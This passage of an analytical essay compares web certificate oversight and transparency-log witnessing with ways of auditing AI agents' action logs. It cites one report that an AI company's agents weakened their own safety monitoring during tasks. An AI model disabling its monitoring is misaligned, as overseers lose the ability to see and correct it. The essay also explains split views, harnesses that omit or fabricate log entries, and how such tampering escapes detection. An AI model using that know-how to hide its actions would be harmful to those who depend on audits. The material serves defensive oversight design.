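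In June 2025 Mozilla's monitoring service had already found invalid signatures on six of eMudhra's revocation lists, which tell browsers which certificates to reject. eMudhra attributed this to the use of an incorrect key in its incident report on Bugzilla (2025), Mozilla's public tracker where CAs explain their failures. Mozilla's record of the 2026 incident links to that report. The link alone doesn't establish a common cause, but people were examining eMudhra's handling of keys two months after the ceremony and still did not find the weak keys.

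After the discovery, eMudhra appointed the accounting firm KPMG to review the incident. Webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) describes KPMG as an independent external reviewer. eMudhra chose its own reviewer, just as CAs choose their regular auditors, though KPMG may still do a thorough job.

Certificate Transparency limited the damage. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public information page about the incident, reports that the logs contain no entries for the affected intermediates from the 18 months in question. An attacker therefore could not have used them against users of Firefox, Chrome, Edge or Safari, which enforce logging. Much other software does not enforce it, and nobody knows whether anyone attacked its users. Hindustan Times' *Centre orders probe as Bengaluru firm eMudhra's key-making error leaves holes* (2026)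 reported no evidence of misuse as of 21 October.

The case also shows that publication achieves little unless somebody checks what is published. Anyone could read the certificates containing the weak public keys, and those keys were enough to work out the private ones. Site owners had a strong incentive to look for certificates bearing their own names but little reason to test an unfamiliar CA's intermediate keys, so that testing depended on whichever researcher happened to take an interest.

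### The browser makers as overseers

Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft have the real power over CAs, because their root programmes decide whose roots go into each company's software. A CA they remove can still sign certificates, but hardly any public website will want a certificate that triggers a warning in Chrome.

The arrangement can work quickly. Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates* records that Mozilla received the report about the keys at 20:06 UTC on Saturday 17 October and had finished blocking them in Firefox by 22:59. Chrome blocked them the same day, and neither browser had to wait for a court or regulator to act. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that its block applied to the keys themselves, so it covered every certificate sharing them and users did not have to update or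 restart anything.

Browser makers also have a reason to be strict. Hurst argues in Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* (2025) that a browser's credibility suffers when a CA it trusts goes wrong. CAs have different interests, because strictness loses them money and customers. Browser makers do much of their oversight in public. Mozilla lists current cases on its *CA/Incident Dashboard* and invites anyone to file a report against a CA, which makes it harder for an overseer and a CA to settle a problem quietly.

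Still, four companies decide who may vouch for every website in the world, and they have their own interests. Google runs a CA, so it sets conditions for competitors such as Amazon. Those conditions can change the whole market. In February 2025 Chrome adopted a rule that a root in its store may be used only to identify websites. Ristić explains in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* that this bars CAs from using the same root for email or for signing software, even outside Chrome. DigiCert, one of the largest CAs, says Chrome will also limit each CA to two active roots for websites from September 2027, and it is moving its customers to new roots as a result.

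The Spanish CA Firmaprofesional had little choice about the first of these rules. In July 2026 Google told it that certificates under one of its roots broke the rule, though none of them had signed anything for a website. The company's incident report, by clopez (2026), in *Firmaprofesional*, shows that it accepted removal without seeking an exemption or a replacement root, and moved its public website certificates to DigiCert's platform. Google could fairly say that the company had plenty of warning, since it had twice confirmed that it would comply and had left three of Google's messages unanswered. But the outcome still reduces the number of independent signers and gives more business to DigiCert, which is already very large.

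Nothing in these cases suggests that Google used its power to favour its own CA. The published reasons are specific enough for outsiders to dispute, and Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft keep separate lists. Separate lists give some protection against a browser maker that wrongly keeps a bad CA, because the others can still remove it. They give much less protection against one that wrongly removes a good CA, because most site owners will have to replace a certificate that Chrome rejects, even if the other three accept it. Any of the largest browser makers therefore has the equivalent of a signer's veto over a CA.

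Sharing the power of removal more widely would make an unfair veto less likely, but it would also have made a three-hour response to eMudhra much harder. For stolen or broken keys, the present concentration of power seems worth its risks, provided that the reasons are public. The argument is weaker for changes such as the two-root limit, because a wider group has time to decide on them.

### Removing a CA on which many sites depend

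A browser maker can block a CA in hours, but every site that uses the CA then needs a new certificate. That gives a large CA some protection against punishment. Browsers stopped trusting DigiNotar at once, but they phased out Symantec, which had millions of websites using its certificates, gradually despite its long list of violations.

Chunghwa Telecom issued 12,911 faulty certificates in 2024, and industry rules required it to revoke them by a deadline. The Stack (2025) reports that the company objected because doing so could disrupt air traffic control, healthcare and parts of the national power grid. Nick France of Sectigo told the same publication that a CA can revoke a certificate with a click, but customers need time to install a replacement, sometimes by physically visiting a machine. Both accounts may be accurate, but a CA becomes harder to discipline when it lets critical services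 depend on certificates they can't replace quickly.

Chrome kept trusting certificates from Chunghwa and Netlock whose earliest log timestamp fell on or before 31 July 2025, and stopped trusting later ones by default. Sites could switch to another CA when their existing certificates expired. This method needs Certificate Transparency because the date comes from the logs. WoSign could backdate its certificates when the only date on them was the one it had written itself, but a CA would now need the help of log operators to do the same.

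A phase-out wouldn't have worked for eMudhra, whose keys anyone could have used to forge new certificates. The difficulty was reaching all the software that trusted the company. Apple's *About the compromised eMudhra intermediate CAs* (2026) explains that each of the six affected intermediates for websites had two certificates, one leading to eMudhra's own root and one signed by Sectigo, so removing eMudhra's root would have left the Sectigo route open. Apple blocked both routes in its browser and in apps that use its security software, but some command-line tools on Macs kept their own list and needed a later update. Greig reports that the intermediates were not due to expire until 2040, so forgotten devices and old software could keep trusting them for years.

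Mozilla also removed eMudhra's root from the list that other software makers copy, which Jackson acknowledged would make some servers unavailable to their users. Mozilla's Bugzilla record *eMudhra* (2026) links to reports of two Indian government websites that would not load. The penalty therefore fell partly on customers who had done nothing except buy a certificate. By then eMudhra had decided to leave the business. Its chairman said that public website certificates brought in only 1% of its revenue and that compliance requirements had made them costly.

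The web can tolerate such removals because another CA can usually take over the work within days or weeks. Groups of AI overseers would have fewer replacements. If the customers in the three-of-five example stopped trusting the two evaluators and removed them but kept the threshold at three, all three remaining bodies would have to sign every day. Lowering the threshold to two would make it easier for a false log to pass. Finding two replacements might take months, and the developer would have to agree to them. Customers who knew this might keep evaluators they had good reason to remove.

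### Who would recognise a false safety attestation

Certificate Transparency depends more on site owners than on the logs. Google could identify Symantec's false certificate because it knew it had never asked for one. It didn't need expertise in Symantec's procedures or access to its premises, and it had a strong reason to care. Every website has an owner in the same position, so checking is spread among millions of parties that the CA doesn't choose.

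Outside parties can check some AI records in this way. If an agent logs a payment through a bank, the bank can compare the entry with its own books. A person recorded as approving an action can say whether they did. The check is less reliable for omissions, because an outside party has to notice that an entry is missing, but someone outside the developer still knows part of what happened.

When a signer attests that an AI model is safe enough to release, nobody is in the position of the site's owner. The developer knows most about the model but has an interest in a favourable finding. Users see only their own conversations with the model. Another evaluator could repeat the tests if the developer gave it access, but if the two evaluators disagreed, no outsider would know which was right. Publishing every attestation in a log would still prevent anyone from quietly withdrawing or rewriting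 one later, but it would not reveal which ones were false.

It also takes a long time to learn from experience whether an auditor's judgement is good. Suppose an auditor attests that a model has less than a 1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year, and the true figure is 5%. There would still be no accident in 19 years out of 20, and the auditor would appear to have been right. Reviewers could count Chunghwa's 12,911 faulty certificates because each one broke a written rule, but an auditor who misjudges risk may not break any rule. Browser makers removed Entrust because of a long public series of small, clear failures. Auditors of a few frontier developers might produce only a handful of findings a year, and most of those would be impossible to score as right or wrong.

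Most proposals for AI signing avoid the web's 1-of-n rule, but letting developers choose their auditor can bring it back. If a regulator approved ten audit firms and accepted a report from any one of them, a developer could pick the most lenient, and that firm would set the standard for all. Developers also have more reason than CA customers to seek out careless checks, which greatly benefit a developer with a doubtful model but do nothing for an honest website.

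The web also has software that enforces the overseers' decisions. Once Chrome distrusts a CA, it warns users, so they do not have to study the case. Many people who rely on an AI audit would have to learn from the news that an auditor had lost its standing and then decide for themselves what to do. An insurer could refuse cover or a regulator could block a release, but only if it had already made its decision depend on the attestation. Even then, withdrawal may come too late. A browser can reject a bad certificate on the next visit, but if a developer has published a model's weights, revoking the attestation does not remove the copies people have downloaded.

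## Witnesses who check that everyone sees the same log

Google could find Symantec's false certificate only because it was searching the same log that browsers relied on. If the log's operator had shown Google a second version without that certificate, the search would have found nothing. A transparency log is a public record that its operator can add to, but nobody can remove or change an entry unnoticed. The mathematics behind this guarantee covers only one version of the log at a time, so witnesses make sure that there is only one version.

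### A tree of four entries

With the hash chain in the running example, the developer has to supply a hash for every later entry to show the insurer that one entry belongs to the log. Transparency logs avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes in pairs.

Suppose the log holds four entries, A, B, C and D, whose hashes are a, b, c and d. With H as the hash function, the developer computes

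p = H(a, b), q = H(c, d), root = H(p, q)

Changing any entry changes the root. The developer signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed summary is called a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. The proof for C consists of d and p. The insurer computes c from the entry, combines it with d to get q, and combines p with q. If the result equals the signed root, C is in the log. The proof needs one more hash each time the log doubles, so a log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 hashes.

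A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Yesterday, before the developer added D, the root was H(p, c). The developer now sends p, c and d. Anyone can combine p with c to get yesterday's root. They can then combine c with d, and p with the result, to get today's root. If the developer had altered A overnight, p would be different, and no set of hashes would produce both roots. The checker sees only hashes, so the entries can stay confidential.

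### Two logs that both pass

Suppose C records that an agent opened files it had no permission to read. The developer could build another log with a harmless entry in C's place, and show the original to the state agency and the altered one to its customers and insurer. Every reader could still confirm each day that the entries they receive are in the log and that the log only grows, because each version is a well-formed log. This is a split view, in which an operator shows different versions of a log to different readers.

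Two readers can expose a split view by comparing checkpoints. The specification *tlog checkpoint* forbids a log from signing two states that no consistency proof can connect, so two conflicting checkpoints signed by the operator prove the breach. But readers who don't know one another rarely compare checkpoints. Brorsson, Pagnin and colleagues report in *Consistency-or-Die* that people have detected a number of split views in web certificate logs. They also judge that WhatsApp, Apple's iMessage and Zoom deployed logs of their users' encryption keys without a satisfactory defence against split views. Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, calls a log without such a defence "just a complicated signature algorithm".

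### What a witness checks

A witness is an outside party that signs a log's current state after checking that it only extends the state it saw before. The *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, one of a set of open specifications from a project named C2SP, lays down how this works:

1. The log sends the witness its new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint the witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two.
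2. The witness confirms that it knows the log and that the log's signature is valid.
3. The witness compares the old size with its own record and tests the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the root must be identical.
4. The witness stores the new checkpoint and returns a signature with the time on it, known as a cosignature.
5. The log attaches the cosignatures to the proofs it gives to readers, who accept an entry only if enough of the witnesses on their own list have signed.

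At step 3, an honest witness that has signed the log containing C will reject any later checkpoint from the altered log. It may also keep the rejected request, which carries the developer's signature, as evidence.

A witness has to check and store in one operation. Otherwise, when handling two requests at once, it could sign a longer log and then overwrite its record with a shorter one, losing the record of entries its signature already covered.

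A witness does little work, because it needs to store only the latest checkpoint of each log. IPng Networks' *Certificate Transparency* describes a trial witness that its operators tested with 50,000 logs and 600 requests a second. When Valsorda added three witnesses to a small public directory of encryption keys, the extra delay was less than a second. Readers never have to contact the witnesses, so the check works even if an attacker controls a reader's internet connection.

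According to the companion specification, *Transparency Log Cosignatures*, a witness's cosignature on a checkpoint normally means that the checkpoint was the largest consistent version of the log the witness had seen at the stated time. The time matters because an operator could otherwise hide recent entries from a reader by serving an old checkpoint. Valsorda's first version lacked this check for people monitoring the log, and he later added it in about 15 lines.

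The statement is weaker for a witness that has just joined, because it has no earlier record and accepts the first checkpoint it receives from the log without a consistency proof. *Meaning of a single cosignature?*, a question on the mailing list of the open-source log project Sigsum, points out that a reader sees one cosignature and not the earlier ones. In the running example, a body that began witnessing in June could not tell whether the developer had rewritten anything in May.

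The specification recommends quantum-resistant cosignatures for new logs. Each is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for the older type. The larger size is not a problem for a log that needs a few of them a day.

### Thousands of witnesses in a test

The witnesses' task is so simple that the group doesn't have to be small. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) set out to make very large groups practical. They found that collecting a separate signature from each witness became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses.

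The CoSi protocol arranges the witnesses in a tree and combines their signatures on the way up into one joint signature, typically under 100 bytes. It also records which witnesses were missing, so signing can continue without a few of them and readers can decide whether enough took part. In a test with round-trip network delays of 200 milliseconds, more than 8,000 witnesses signed in under two seconds. The largest test used 33,000 witnesses. Adding CoSi to an existing certificate log required changing 315 lines of code.

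These witnesses ran on a research testbed, so the experiment measured speed but did not test whether thousands of independent organisations would take part. Syta and colleagues suggested using existing groups, such as the operators of more than 1,000 top-level internet domains, or a country's banks. A frontier developer's larger customers could witness its log, since they have a reason to want a single version and would see only hashes.

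### How many witnesses must sign

A higher threshold protects against split views because any two large groups drawn from the same witnesses must have members in common. If there are n witnesses and each version of the log needs k signatures, the two groups of signers contain 2k places between them. Only n different witnesses can fill those places, so at least

2k − n

witnesses must have signed both versions. An honest witness never signs two conflicting versions. A split view therefore succeeds only if everyone in the overlap is dishonest, and it is impossible if the overlap is larger than the number of dishonest witnesses.

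The three-of-five rule from the running example does badly on this test because its overlap is only 2 × 3 − 5 = 1, so one dishonest body is enough for a split view. If each body has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the illustrative figure used earlier, the chance that at least one of the five is corrupt is 22.6%. A four-of-five rule raises the overlap to three, and the chance that at least three bodies are corrupt is only 0.12%. However, as calculated earlier, that rule carries a 2.3% chance that absences block the log.

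In a post to the Sigsum mailing list, Niels Möller asked how high the threshold must be if the log is to keep working and stay safe with exactly k honest witnesses. The other n − k may then be dishonest, and may either refuse to sign or sign everything. The overlap has to exceed their number:

2k − n > n − k, which gives k > 2n/3

The smallest whole number that satisfies this is k = 1 + floor(2n/3), where "floor" means rounding down. The second column below lists Möller's thresholds for up to ten witnesses, and the other columns follow from them.

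| Witnesses (n) | Smallest threshold (k) | Overlap (2k − n) | Dishonest or absent witnesses tolerated (n − k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 3 |

A log needs at least four witnesses to keep working when one is dishonest or absent. With four, signatures from three are enough.

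A five-of-eight rule tolerates only one dishonest witness, the same as three-of-four, because its overlap is 2 × 5 − 8 = 2. If two of the eight are dishonest, the operator can show one version to three of the six honest witnesses and another to the remaining three. Both dishonest witnesses sign both versions, so each reaches five signatures. If only one is dishonest, the seven honest witnesses split three and four, so the versions get four and five signatures, and readers reject the one with four. Five-of-eight can survive three absences, which may be why someone would choose it, but withstanding two dishonest witnesses would require raising the threshold to six.

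A log can withstand one more colluding witness for every three witnesses added. Syta and colleagues cite the general result that tolerating f arbitrary failures takes 3f + 1 participants, which matches the steps in the table at four, seven and ten witnesses. A log would need more than 3,000 witnesses to withstand 1,000 that collude.

Valsorda describes a way to keep the threshold low for most users. They could accept signatures from any three of ten witness operators, provided that the monitors, who search the log for bad entries, regularly receive signatures from at least eight. Because three and eight add up to more than ten, at least one operator must have signed both what the users see and what the monitors see. This protects users only if at least one operator in that overlap is honest, so with one dishonest operator among the ten, the monitors would need nine signatures. The arrangement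 also needs a dependable way to deliver the extra signatures to monitors, which the C2SP protocol still lists as undecided.

### Several signatures from one authority

A flaw in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore software signatures, became public in July 2026. Users could configure the library to require confirmation from several logs, so that one compromised log would not be enough. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* explains that the library counted entries instead of logs. An attacker who controlled one log could therefore meet the requirement by forging several entries at different positions in it. The library had a similar flaw in how it handled timestamps from certificate logs.

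GitLab's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) dates the advisory to 9 July. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026), an entry by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as medium, at 5.9, and lists 1.2.0 as the fixed version, while Docker Scout's text recommends version 1.1.5. Cosign, another Sigstore tool, was unaffected because it requires confirmation from only one log and so had no protection of this kind in the first place.

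A threshold has to be based on the number of independent authorities, which can be smaller than the number of valid signatures. Software can be written to recognise two entries from the same log, but it can't detect that two witnesses with different names and keys belong to the same owner, so the person who writes the list has to check who owns them.

The public witnesses available in 2026 show how hard it is to write a good list. Sigsum (2025) released its first built-in policy that uses production logs and witnesses, meaning ones their operators intend for real use. The policy names three witnesses, run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg (2026) acknowledges in *Named policies for Sigsum* that all three companies have the same parent. If the parent ordered them to cooperate with a split view, a threshold of three would offer no more protection than a threshold of one.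 Sigsum plans to add more independent witnesses in later policies. Users will have to adopt a new policy to benefit, because Sigsum doesn't change policies after release, so that old proofs stay valid.

Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes a different group of witnesses, made up of 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians around the world. Dividing the devices among custodians makes it harder to coerce everyone at once. But Transparency.dev counts the devices as a single "reputational unit", because TrustFabric, a team at Google, operates the network.

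Valsorda's own demonstration depends in a subtler way on the honesty of its operator. His company, Geomys, runs the key directory, which requires signatures from two of three witnesses. TrustFabric, Mullvad and Geomys run one witness each. Any two different pairs of witnesses share one member, so if Geomys turned dishonest, its witness could sign one version of the directory with TrustFabric and another with Mullvad. That hardly matters in a demonstration that uses test witnesses. An AI developer that copied the arrangement and included its own witness would have much more to gain from signing two versions.

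More independent operators are preparing to join. The Witness Network, a public project, keeps lists of logs that participating witnesses load automatically, so a new log can get several witnesses with one request. Most of these services are still trials:

- In April 2026 Google TrustFabric offered witnesses for development and for staging, the last stage of testing before real use. Its production witness was still in preparation.
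- IPng Networks runs a testing witness and a staging witness, and has no launch date for its production witness.
- Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that its service has "decent odds of encountering bugs" and that no alarm wakes anyone if it fails.

An AI developer that wanted four unrelated witnesses with a commitment to stay available would probably have to negotiate with them one by one.

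Brorsson and colleagues doubt that any fixed outside committee can protect a service with a billion users. They argue that a small committee is too easy to corrupt, and that finding enough trustworthy members for a large one is difficult. They propose drawing a new committee at random from the service's users in each period. The members stay unknown until they have endorsed what they saw, so an attacker can't tell whom to bribe. The idea suits a messaging service better than an audit log with a few dozen readers, where a random draw would keep choosing the same people.

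Some devices can't check a quorum because they are too slow or follow an older standard. For these, Sigsum released a tool in June 2026 that makes a security key sign only data already logged under a chosen policy. The device then has to check just one ordinary signature, but it also has to trust the security key.

### What a witness never judges

A witness confirms that a log has one history but doesn't judge what that history contains. Transparency.dev gives the example of a log for firmware, the software built into devices. A witness to that log can't tell whether the firmware is legitimate. If an AI developer records that a person approved a payment when nobody did, every honest witness will sign the false entry. They will also sign an accurate entry showing that an agent sent money to a fraudster, and they can't detect events the developer never logged.

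Monitors are responsible for finding false or harmful entries, and they need to know something about the events to do so. A witness helps them by guaranteeing that they examine the same entry everyone else received. This also deters people who need secrecy. Syta and colleagues point out that a thief who has a log's signing key and wants to fool one victim must either corrupt enough witnesses or show the forgery to an honest one.

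A witness can refuse to sign only for a few mechanical reasons, such as an invalid proof. Leaving out judgement gives the witness little room to do the developer a favour or hold out for a concession. If it rejects a valid checkpoint, anyone with the proof can show that it was wrong.

Witnesses can do somewhat more if their operators choose. Syta and colleagues suggest that witnesses refuse timestamps far from the present time, or a second program file with the same version number. The C2SP specification lets operators attach further meanings to a cosignature, such as that they have kept a full copy of the log, but they must tell readers in advance what a given key's signature means.

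Each of the five bodies in the running example uses one signature to cover both checking the log's history and sampling its entries. If the signatures were separate, customers could require four of five for the history, which software can check in a moment, and three of five for the sampling, which requires access and staff.

### Logs of the software on AI servers

Two large AI services already use transparency logs, though they log the software on their servers rather than an agent's actions. Meta's *Private Processing Technical Whitepaper* requires that nobody between the user's phone and the server, including Meta, can decrypt a request. But the server must decrypt the request to answer it, so the user's privacy depends on what software the server runs.

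Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* introduced a comparable service for requests that need larger models than a phone can run. In the announcement, as Willison (2024) quotes it, Apple promised to publish the software and list it in a tamper-proof log. An iPhone sends data only to a server that can prove it runs listed software. To install a version that copied users' requests, Apple or an intruder would have to list it where researchers could find it. A split view would defeat this protection, because the targeted phone could receive a log that included the malicious version while researchers received one that didn't.

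Apple alone decides which software its devices accept. In 2026 it extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, and *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* stresses that devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. The announcement names no outside witness for the log. Apple is stricter about hardware it doesn't make. It keeps an append-only ledger of every Google machine in the service, and where a compromised component could leak users' data, it requires evidence rooted in at least two independent vendors. Researchers can inspect the published programs and, through Apple's bug bounty programme, test live servers.

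Apple also has an outside auditor, the accounting firm Ernst & Young, which examined the company's statement about its controls over preparing these servers, for the year to April 2026 (Apple, 2026). The audit doesn't replace a witness, because it covered procedures over a past period, while a witness would sign each new state of the log before any phone relied on it.

Meta gives a more direct role to an outside company, Cloudflare, which keeps the log for Private Processing. NCC Group notes that the log covers hashes of the language model's prompts as well as the server software. Meta uses the same arrangement for WhatsApp's Incognito Chat, a private way to talk to its AI, and PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* reported in 2026 that Cloudflare still kept the log. This is in effect a one-of-one rule, which has no margin for failure in the table.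 It protects users from Meta for as long as Cloudflare is honest and competent.

The quality of the entries matters too. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025), a security review, found that outsiders could not reproduce Meta's server images, which makes it harder to check what a logged image contains. It also found that log entries did not expire, so an outdated version could remain acceptable after Meta had replaced it. NCC Group considered attacks on the hardware infeasible only if the logs include the machines' identities.

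Either company could add outside witnesses without revealing secrets, because witnesses see only hashes. Availability is a better reason for caution, since a phone that required cosignatures would not use the service if they were missing. But server software changes far less often than users send requests, and phones could keep using the last witnessed version, so a witness outage of a few hours would probably only delay an update.

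## What a signature on an AI agent's log proves

Witnesses can establish that a developer's log has only one history, but the developer still writes every entry. Whether the log is accurate and complete depends on what happens before anyone signs.

### From the tool call to the signed entry

Suppose a customer of the developer in the running example asks an AI agent to email a contract to a lawyer. The language model can't send email itself. It produces a tool call, a piece of text that names the tool, the recipient and the attachment. A program called the harness turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model, as Reid and colleagues explain. The record of the email can go wrong at each of these steps:

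1. The harness receives the tool call. It can discard or change the call without recording that it did so.
2. The harness asks a policy service whether the call may go ahead. The service can allow it and then lose its record of the decision in a crash.
3. A mail server sends the email. Whoever runs the server has evidence of the sending, but the developer's log may never draw on it.
4. The harness passes the result back to the model. It can report a success that didn't happen.
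5. The harness writes a log entry. It can omit the email, alter the recipient or invent an action.
6. The developer adds the entry to the hash chain and signs it. It can still rewrite the chain until somebody outside has a copy of the latest hash.
7. The five bodies sign the latest hash. From then on, they can detect a change to any entry it covers.

The cryptography begins at step 6, so if the harness leaves the email out of the log at step 5, the developer and all five bodies will sign a log without it.

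### Integrity and completeness

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries since the developer wrote them. It is complete if it contains everything that belongs in it. Zhao notes that financial auditors already test completeness separately from whether the recorded events took place.

Designers of agent logs have mostly worked on integrity, and even that is rare in practice. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades logs from level 0, where anyone can edit entries undetected, to level 3, where signatures let outsiders check them. Only two of the approaches it surveys offer cryptographic protection or other evidence of tampering. Even a level 3 log can be incomplete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder can protect only the events that reach it.

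A log can lose entries even when no one is dishonest. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, imagines an agent that issues a $450 refund just before the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of entries. The hash chain still verifies after the restart, because a chain missing its latest entries is still valid. Shaw reproduced this failure with a database that confirmed each entry before saving it to disk. Over five runs, crashes lost the records of seven decisions that the client had already received, and every chain passed its check.

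The remedy is to save the record before answering the agent. Shaw tested a policy service built this way with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, network failures and full disks. Across 70 runs and 155,946 requests, every decision that reached the client was in the chain. All the tests ran on one laptop, where the service could handle about 58 decisions a second for each customer organisation. When the service can't save a record, it gives no answer, and the agent then carries on and leaves a note of the gap unless the operator has chosen to make it stop.

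Deliberate deletion from the end of a log is just as hard to detect. The prototype in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* detected every edit its designers made to an entry, but not their deletion of the newest entries, because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. A witness would detect the removal of entries from yesterday's log, but not the removal of an entry before the developer sent today's hash.

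*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of agents, places recorders outside the agents at five points, including model calls, tool calls and messages between agents. Each recorder numbers its entries, so a missing entry shows up as a skipped number. The numbering can't reveal an action that took a route without a recorder.

### Two histories with the same log

Zhao proves that the audited party's own log cannot support some claims, however well it is signed. The proof assumes that the audited party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any, and that independent writers, such as a mail gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. An auditor must judge a claim "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". One example is the claim that a person approved every email with an attachment that an agent sent outside a firm in March.

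Suppose the log contains two emails, both approved. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third, unapproved email that the firm left out of the log. The log, the signatures, the hash chain and any checkpoint that an outsider holds would be identical in both cases, because they depend only on the two recorded emails. An auditor who reads nothing else must therefore reach the same verdict in both cases on whether the agent sent only approved emails. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

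Raising the threshold doesn't help, because even if all five bodies in the running example are honest and sign, they have still seen only the two emails. The argument stops applying when there is an independent record that would differ between the two histories. For example, if every outgoing email has to pass through a gateway outside the firm's control, the third email appears in the gateway's log.

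Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. A single email with no matching entry in a complete record of approvals contradicts the claim about March, while supporting the claim requires a match for every email. Even a clear discrepancy may be inconclusive. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, the agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway recorded four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged route, the log may have lost it, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on that email stays undecidable until a record identifies the program that sent it.

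This short proof is useful to a buyer whose supplier offers "tamper-proof logs" as evidence that its agents behaved well, even if its conclusion may look obvious. The weaker part is the assumption that the second writer is independent. Zhao counts a gateway or approval server run by other teams in the same firm as independent, which is reasonable when the firm wants to check one of its agents. A regulator that wants to check the firm can't rely on this, because the same management can give orders to all the teams.

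### The 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain detected none of 28 false records and an outside log detected all of them. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified aider, a harness for programming agents, to keep a hash chain over its own record and falsify that record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never produced in the other 14. The chain verified every time because the harness computed the hashes from the false text.

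The outside log, called a ledger, recorded all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness started and every file it changed. A separate process wrote the ledger, and the harness could not control it. Software then compared the ledger with the record, which exposed all 28 falsehoods. Anything found only in the ledger was an omission from the record, and anything found only in the record was an invention or an alteration.

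Those cases were easy because the researchers knew what they had falsified. In a harder test, they fixed the comparison rules before any of the records existed and used a model from another company. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. An earlier test on five record formats shows how much such results depend on the rules. The software found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when only the exceptions named in advance were applied. Most of these false alarms came from one harmless condition, and only one false alarm remained after the researchers extended the list of exceptions.

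Careful reading was a poor substitute for the second log. The best of three AI models flagged 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, judging in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records. Staff at the five bodies in the running example should therefore not rely on close reading to spot a doctored log.

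The comparison also exposed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither it nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, its records were missing tool calls for this or a similar reason, although each record looked complete. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

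The ledger also has gaps. When the researchers had a harness write a false test result in the record and show the same result to the model, the ledger of model traffic contained the false result too. The ledger of programs still exposed it in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide, because the test program had ended with a failure code. A false final result that never goes back to the model is harder to catch. The trials were small, with 14 programming tasks of at most seven minutes each.

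### Who keeps the second record

Dai and colleagues assume the ledger's operator is honest. They tested this by comparing the ledger with the model provider's own copies of 708 model calls, and all of them matched exactly. That check works when the provider and the operator are different companies. The frontier developer in the running example is both, so it would hold the agents' log, the ledger and the provider's copies.

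The developer's customers therefore need records kept by outside services where the agent's actions take effect, such as the mail service, the bank or the software host. Zhao recommends sending every important type of action through a component the agent doesn't control, making that component the second writer and comparing the two records routinely. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, which is another reason to keep records elsewhere.

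In the running example, each body takes a sample of log entries and checks them against records kept elsewhere. This can reveal invented entries but not missing ones, however large the sample, because a missing entry can't be drawn. To find omissions, the bodies have to start from the outside records and look for each action in the log. Suppose the mail service sent 10,000 emails for the agents in a day and the developer left 100 of them out of the log. A random sample of 300 emails from the service's records would include at least one of the missing ones about 95% of the time. If the developer had left out only one, the chance of sampling it would be 3%, so the bodies would do better to have software compare all 10,000 with the log.

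Some mismatches between the log and outside records will be innocent. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 recorded decisions reached the client after it had stopped waiting, and 287 requests got no answer although the service had recorded a decision. An auditor who assumed that every allowed action was carried out would look for actions that never took place. Outside records also contain private information, so Zhao would keep only the fields needed to settle the claim.

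For some conduct, no outside service has a record. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, study how to assign responsibility when a group of agents causes harm. Every message between agents carries a signature and cites the messages it acts on, so if someone deletes a message that others cite, the auditor can see that it is missing and who wrote it. The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- The auditor can run the whole system again exactly as before. With models hosted by another company, the results become statistical.
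- Agents influence one another only through the recorded channel.
- Nobody steals a signing key, although those who hold keys may be malicious.

Du and Chen measured what happens when the second assumption fails. When they moved 31% of the coordination off the record, their method missed some of the guilty agents' responsibility, amounting to 0.157 on a scale from 0 to 1. It didn't shift that blame onto innocent agents in any of 1,200 simulated cases. The researchers chose the 31% for their simulation, so a real group of agents could hide more.

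### Hardware attestation adds the chip's maker

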